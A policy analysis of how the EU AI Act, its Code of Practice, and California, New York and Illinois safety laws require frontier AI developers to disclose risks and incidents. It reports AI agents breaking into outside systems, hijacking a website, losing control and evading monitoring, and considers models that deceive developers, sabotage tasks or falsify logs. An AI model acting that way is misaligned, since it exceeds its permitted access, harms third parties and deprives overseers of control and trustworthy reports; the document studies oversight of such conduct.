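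The FTC's chatbot study focused on children because of the agency's priorities more than the limits of its power. Section 6(b) covers a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", which is broad enough to include how a developer supervises its internal agents. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships, which covered OpenAI and Anthropic, was about competition and had little to do with deceived consumers. Different commissioners could ask the same companies about sandbox escapes without waiting for a misleading advertisement.

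### A label for chatbots

The EU addresses one kind of deception in advance. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, the provider of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Other parts of the article require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. The maximum fine for violations is the same as for breaking the rule on training data summaries.

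This is a true disclosure duty, since a provider must disclose the information even if it has advertised nothing. The information can be valuable to someone talking to a customer service line, but it concerns only the nature of the conversation, not the model's training, abilities, tests or past failures.

Article 50 also doesn't fully address the deception that Florida alleges. Florida accuses OpenAI of making ChatGPT seem human through first-person pronouns and emotional language. It argues that even users who know they are talking to a machine may come to believe that the machine is aware and cares about them. Brooks knew that ChatGPT was an AI and still believed its claims about cryptography. A provider can comply with Article 50 by displaying "You are chatting with an AI", whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

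## Product safety: model reports and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with the dangers of the most capable models in separate rules that take much of their structure from EU product safety law.

A company that wants to sell a teddy bear in the EU must work out how the bear could hurt a child. It checks whether the eyes come off, whether the fur catches fire easily and whether the dye is toxic. It keeps the analysis and test results in a technical file for ten years, and puts the CE mark on the bear to declare that it meets EU requirements. Officials do not approve the bear in advance, but national market surveillance authorities can demand the file, test bears from shops and order a recall.

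Parents have no right to see the file, but they can manage without it because a consumer group can buy the bear and test whether its eyes come off. A frontier model is much harder to check from outside, since a researcher with an ordinary subscription can only test the version with safeguards. The public therefore loses more from secrecy when the product is a model.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

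Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The developer must also explain where its data came from and how it cleaned and filtered the data.

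The technical documentation required by Annex XI could show whether a developer had filtered out hazardous virology, which the biosecurity researcher wanted to know. Annex XI is not limited to illegal content, and it covers the reasons for design choices, which Orr found missing from lists of data. But only the AI Office and national authorities can demand the documentation.

Annex XII, which *Transparency towards Stakeholders* reproduces, entitles companies that build products on the model to a shorter set of facts. A hospital that makes a chatbot for its patients, for example, should learn the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. In principle, the hospital could learn more about data filtering than the biosecurity researcher can. Annex XII does not list the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

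Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it (red-teaming), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Annex XI also requires the documentation to cover the evaluation results and any red-teaming.

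The Act includes little guidance on how to do any of this. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

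### Inside a model report

The chapter's main document is the model report, which the developer sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends its reasons for release straight away. The developer does not have to wait for the Office's approval.

The report starts with a general description of the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and training. The developer must describe how people have used the model so far, including to build, supervise or test other models. The developer must also explain how it wants the model to behave, which topics the model should refuse to discuss, and what standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

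A model report must give much more context for evaluation results than a system card has to. The developer must include every result that matters for understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also describe its elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, for example with better tools or more computing time. Finally, it must state what access and resources the testers had.

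For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents a developer from picking five runs in which the model behaved well. But if a model sabotaged its task in 5% of runs, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The developer must also include any run that materially affects the assessment, though it decides which runs those are. The Office can ask for more random samples.

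The developer then estimates how likely each systemic risk is and how severe the harm would be. It can give a percentage range and a cost in euros, or a label such as "moderate". Numbers would be much more useful to a researcher because later events could show them to be wrong, while almost any outcome would fit "moderate". The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a fully elicited model, which shows how much the risk depends on the safeguards working.

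The developer must describe all its safeguards and their limitations. The code lists filtering the training data as an example of a safeguard, so a developer that removed hazardous virology data to make its model safer should say so here too. The developer also states which attackers its security is meant to keep out. One group defined in the code has the skills of about ten experienced professionals and spends several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

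The AI Office also receives reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must justify doing so.

The developer's reasons for releasing the model may be the most useful part of the model report for a safety researcher. The developer must give a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, say how large a safety margin it left, and name the conditions under which the argument would fail. For instance, a developer might write that its biological safeguards are adequate as long as no outside tool lets novices complete a particular laboratory procedure. The developer must also explain who or what outside the company influenced the decision to release the model.

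Finally, the developer outlines how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list.

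xAI's choice is interesting because the company is suing California to avoid describing its training data in public. It was willing to promise the AI Office unredacted reports on its models' dangers, but not to sign the chapters on copyright and transparency. That suggests a company may object less to disclosing risks in confidence than to disclosing its data, although xAI still has to publish the training data summary.

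Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does. It could give the Office the same facts in another form, or argue that the Act does not require some of them, such as the five random samples or the six-month plans. Signatories expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

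### Confidential reports and public summaries

The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A few independent researchers may still see parts of a report. The Office has a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and it can appoint experts to evaluate a model. These experts must keep what they learn confidential.

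Other researchers can request the report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can withhold it to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The code requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. It does not have to include the random samples, the full argument for release or the plans for the next six months. A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

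Article 78 restricts the authorities but leaves the developer free to publish the whole report. If a company's public system card omits something it told the AI Office, company policy is at least part of the reason. The legal basis explains why the company had to record the information but did not have to publish it.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the text of the model's reasoning. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access is the nearest equivalent to buying a product and testing its safety. But signatories still set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and evaluators have no right to check their findings against the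 confidential report.

### Does confidentiality make reports franker?

The usual defence of confidentiality is that companies will disclose more if they can trust the recipient. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* says that the law protects what companies hand over, and that they are expected to be forthright in return. Recent lawsuits make this argument more plausible, because Florida and California have both used OpenAI's own publications against it, and a state attorney general cannot easily quote a confidential report held in Brussels.

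Aviation offers some support too. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report. But NASA has no power to punish anyone, whereas the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it. Admitting to a weak safeguard might prompt an investigation. NASA also removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a database, so outside researchers can study them. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to do anything similar.

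Nobody outside the AI Office can compare the confidential reports with the public documents, so there is no good evidence on how frank the confidential reports are. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories including three civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. They seem right whether or not confidentiality encourages honesty, because an honest developer can still run a bad test.

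### Choices that look like measurements

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office can demand results and methods but cannot tell which parts are value judgments, because developers present those judgments as technical details.

Her best example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about viruses and answers 50 of the rest correctly. It scores 80% under OpenAI's method and 50% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's method is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one, but a later model could score higher just because it refuses more often.

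Another example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better science might measure the loss of monitorability more precisely, but it would not settle how much loss is acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make such judgments. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principle, and the Office could then compare their answers.

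She somewhat understates what the code already requires. A model report must explain how the developer scored its tests and why it decided to go ahead, and the code lists reasoning that has become less legible to humans among the things to report. Both of her Astra examples come from OpenAI's public system card, so the company did not hide those choices. But she is right that developers largely decide how much justification to give. If one explains its treatment of refusals in a paragraph and another in a footnote, the AI Office will struggle to compare them. A standard list would make that easier.

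### Models that never reach the market

A frontier model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. Safety duties that start at the point of sale therefore suit frontier models less well than they suit toys, whose prototypes rarely hurt anyone.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Another provision excludes models built solely for scientific research. Recital 97 says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected.

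Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it for six months to write training code and supervise other models, but decides not to sell it. The developer never has to send a model report, because that duty arises only when a model goes on the market. If it instead sells the model in July, the AI Office gets a report that covers the internal use, but only six months after that use began. Recital 97 might not exempt the developer if code written by the unreleased model was used to build a model it does sell, since that work could then count as essential to a product, but the recital does not settle the point.

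Some other provisions apply earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, even if training is still under way. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main pre-training run, and signatories to the code commit to assessing risks throughout that cycle. Read broadly, the Act does not let a developer ignore a dangerous experiment simply because the model is unfinished. A narrower reading is that Article 2(8) excludes such experiments from the Act, and a voluntary code cannot bring them back in.

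Even on the broad reading, the developer has to assess the risks of internal use before it has to report them. Because the disclosure duties are based on product safety, they cover most of the six safety questions once a model is on sale, but before then the AI Office may get the answers late or never.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for these reports.

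| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its models poorly may therefore report an incident months after it happens without missing the deadline.

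The first report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes the root cause and any safeguards that failed. These reports are close to the dated account of failures that safety researchers would like to see. The developer sends them to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities, but the code does not require it to tell the public.

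The Act's definition of a serious incident fits accidents with clear victims much better than it fits warning signs. If an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server and an engineer deleted the copy an hour later, the developer could reasonably argue that nothing reportable had happened. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches mentions this kind of escape, but the Act's definition does not, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail. The code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss can oblige the developer to update its model report, and data on near misses may appear in a later incident report, but no deadline applies to reporting a near miss by itself.

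It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger the duty. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no formal report on two other cases. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

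In one case, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software package registry, in May 2026. Independent security researchers made the case public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. In the other case, its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. That would be consistent with the Act's wording, because neither case involved an obvious death, injury or collapse of infrastructure. Safety researchers would still want to know that agents had taken over someone else's website.

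### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 has let the Commission demand documents and information from developers, and it can fine them for false or misleading answers. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are standard remedies for a dangerous product, but some of them work badly for AI. A recall has little effect on a model that only the developer's staff use, and it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

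The first formal requests, in late August, went beyond copyright. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies that received requests, and said that others had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

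In October the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

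California demanded similar information from OpenAI, then published the figure of more than 80 losses of control in its court complaint. If OpenAI gives the AI Office a full list, Article 78 will probably keep most of it from the public, at least until the Commission publishes a decision. The EU may therefore find out more about the incidents than California did but tell its citizens less.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The research exemption is likely to be a central issue. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned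 whether the Act covers such research.

### Evidence for injured people

Neither the AI Act nor the code entitles an injured person to see a model report, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive could help some injured people. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This is a considerable change for much of Europe, where claimants have traditionally had far less access to their opponents' documents than Americans get through discovery.

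A family in Lyon who believe that a chatbot encouraged their son to kill himself could show the court his conversations and ask for the developer's tests of how the model responds to suicidal users. They might also be able to obtain the relevant pages of a model report. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. The family's lawyers might therefore read the test results without being allowed to pass them on to researchers.

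Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. A company could not claim under the directive if an AI agent broke into its servers. Models already on sale remain under the 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure rule, but a substantial update can count as a new product. Developers update their models often, so many could come under the new rules fairly soon.

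## Laws written for AI safety: California, New York, Illinois and the bills in Congress

The EU adapted product safety law to frontier models. California, New York and Illinois passed statutes that aim to prevent AI catastrophes and borrow from no older body of law. This difference makes it possible to test how much a duty's legal basis affects what developers disclose.

California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would decide how to manage their models' risks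 and disclose their evidence, and the government would check it.

Legislators cited the report in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report certain risks and incidents. It sets no minimum level of safety for models.

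### Who has to disclose

The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so some of its duties can begin before it has a model to sell.

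Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and, if it released the model, publish seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and the languages the model supports, but the act sets no penalty if it fails to do so.

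### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how it responds if they could, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

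The developer chooses what its framework says. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Two companies could both comply even if one treated a model as dangerous once it helps a novice grow a known virus, and the other only once it helps an expert design a new one. But each company must then keep to what it wrote, which makes its framework more reliable evidence than a voluntary promise.

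When a large developer releases a new model, California also requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can include these summaries in a system card. The model report for the EU's AI Office must contain much more, such as random samples of test results and the resources the testers had, but California's summaries are public.

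Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore at least know that something is missing, which they can seldom learn from the EU's summaries of training data.

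SB 53 does not require developers to describe their training data. The biosecurity researcher from the earlier sections would learn that a developer had filtered hazardous virology out of that data only if the developer counted the filtering as a safeguard and chose to describe it. A developer that relied on blocking dangerous answers might never mention its training data.

### Risks inside the company

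A developer that uses a model internally but never sells it does not have to send the EU a model report. But if it is a large developer in California, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

This duty is the clearest sign that a law's safety purpose changes what developers disclose, because copyright owners and consumers have little reason to ask about a model they cannot use.

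However, the office gets only a summary of the assessment the developer chose to make, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying tests. The act also does not list specific facts to report, such as how long a model works without human direction. Only office staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Independent researchers will see only the framework's general description of how the company manages internal use.

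### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of SB 53's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing or using it, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

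- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

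California's list omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories to the EU code must always examine. It also omits most of the harms alleged in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred users to kill themselves over several years, each death would probably count as a separate incident.

The second important term is "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

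1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

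A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The form is not required to cover the cause or what the company changed afterwards.

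### An attack with 48 victims

Suppose a man follows a frontier model's expert-level advice to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a railway station. Nine people die and 39 suffer serious injuries. The contamination ruins $900 million worth of trains and buildings.

The developer may not have to report this attack to California. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, which did what its user asked and did not deceive its developer. The only other ground for reporting is that a catastrophic risk materialised, but the attack harmed 48 people, when the definition requires more than 50, and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

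The state could reply that an attack can pose a catastrophic risk even if the harm it causes falls short of a catastrophe. The same attack at rush hour might have killed hundreds of people. This reading of the text is plausible and probably better for public safety. But the developer is the first to decide whether to report, and it would have a respectable argument for not reporting, which it would have lacked if three more people had been seriously injured.

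The developer still could not publish a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its model, and it would have to follow whatever its own framework says about responding to such events. Any member of the public could report the attack to the office. But none of this would require the developer to tell the state what its model contributed.

The EU's code of practice gives a developer ten days to report that its model's involvement led to a death, so the company would have to report the attack to the EU even if California didn't require a report. Product safety law protects each person a product might injure, and in this case it provides better warning than a statute designed for catastrophes.

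California's reporting thresholds are also uneven. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, for example if an agent that had escaped the developer's control crashed a delivery robot into a pedestrian and broke her arm. But if someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services until someone was hurt as a result. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report the theft.

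Near misses matter to safety researchers because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. The fourth type of incident, deception, is the only one that does not require actual harm, but the developer still has to judge whether the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If an agent falsified a log to finish a routine task, the incident might not meet that test, although several such incidents would be a useful warning.

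Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrowness, arguing that it leaves room for experimentation while giving the state the data it needs. Reports of every misbehaving agent could overwhelm a small office, but the office could ask for near misses in quarterly batches, and a form with four fields would take a developer little effort.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another weakness in state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to keep the unredacted version of its framework for five years, but not the logs of an agent that caused a death.

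### Employees as a source of information

The state relies partly on employees to report problems because it cannot observe what happens inside the companies. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and their directors must normally receive its reports every quarter.

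SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might be the first to see an AI agent misusing them, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Neither the new protection nor the anonymous channel covers talking to a journalist or an independent researcher.

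### The first year

SB 53 has already let an outsider check a company's conduct against its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework under the law. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. These categories closely match the risks in the EU code, which suggests that OpenAI wrote one document with several laws in mind.

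OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a risk tier. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and says the new framework explains how the company's existing practices fit specific legal requirements.

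In the older assessments, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, its highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. A safety researcher learns more from that than from a tier number. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI's defence does not explain that omission. The summer's incidents had made loss of control the most urgent risk.

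The dispute shows the weakness of letting companies write the rules. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan and Forlini. A promise to carry out specific assessments is much easier to break than one to "consider relevant risks," so the law encourages vague frameworks, much as deception law encourages vague advertising. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If a court counted one violation for each release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

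Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The prediction looks accurate so far, but the case also supports public disclosure, because the Midas Project needed no inside information to compare two documents that anyone can download.

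California's main action against a frontier developer in 2026, its November lawsuit against OpenAI, relied on older laws. The lawsuit revealed the company's 80 losses of control, which had not appeared in any incident summary under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services does not start publishing those annual summaries until 2027, and they will combine the reports and remove identifying details. The state is also monitoring compliance with California law across the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

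In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues of how to put SB 53 into practice. They argue that the law addresses an "evidence dilemma": legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for better laws later. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

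They also stress that officials have yet to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These choices could matter as much as the statute's text. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is less favourable. It compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement.

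Expertise on these questions is scarce, and people move between the institutions involved. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report's findings, which are critical of the existing system, but California will need evaluators who do not depend on AI companies for their next job.

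California is already considering a stronger law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to draw up recommendations, summarised by his office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and expand incident reporting. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit recursive self-improvement.

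Two recent Californian laws set rules for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. As Moses explains, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. If testers could publish their findings, independent testing would improve answers to the questions about dangerous capabilities and safeguards much more than another company-written summary would.

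### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. But according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

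Developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A financial regulator is used to supervising companies continuously, which may suit AI developers better than a system built around emergencies. But the office is starting small, and Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that hire only in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a separate team to enforce the law.

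The choice of regulator could affect who else sees the reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state that received a puzzling report could then check whether other states had seen something similar, though independent researchers would still have no access.

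Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. The act is modelled on the laws of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Its main addition is an annual audit of each developer's safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

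An auditor could check whether a company had carried out the assessments in its framework, without waiting for a nonprofit to notice that they were missing. Audits would improve answers about safeguards most, but their value will depend on what the auditor can see. A reviewer who reads policies and interviews managers may confirm that a monitoring system exists, but someone has to attack the system to find out whether it works.

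The three laws are similar enough that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats them as one approach, built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require developers to disclose how they ran whichever tests they chose, since researchers will need that information whatever the tests are.

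### The choices before Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and the proposals before it differ in how they would give the government information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Officials would then learn about dangerous capabilities from tests as well as from what companies report about themselves.

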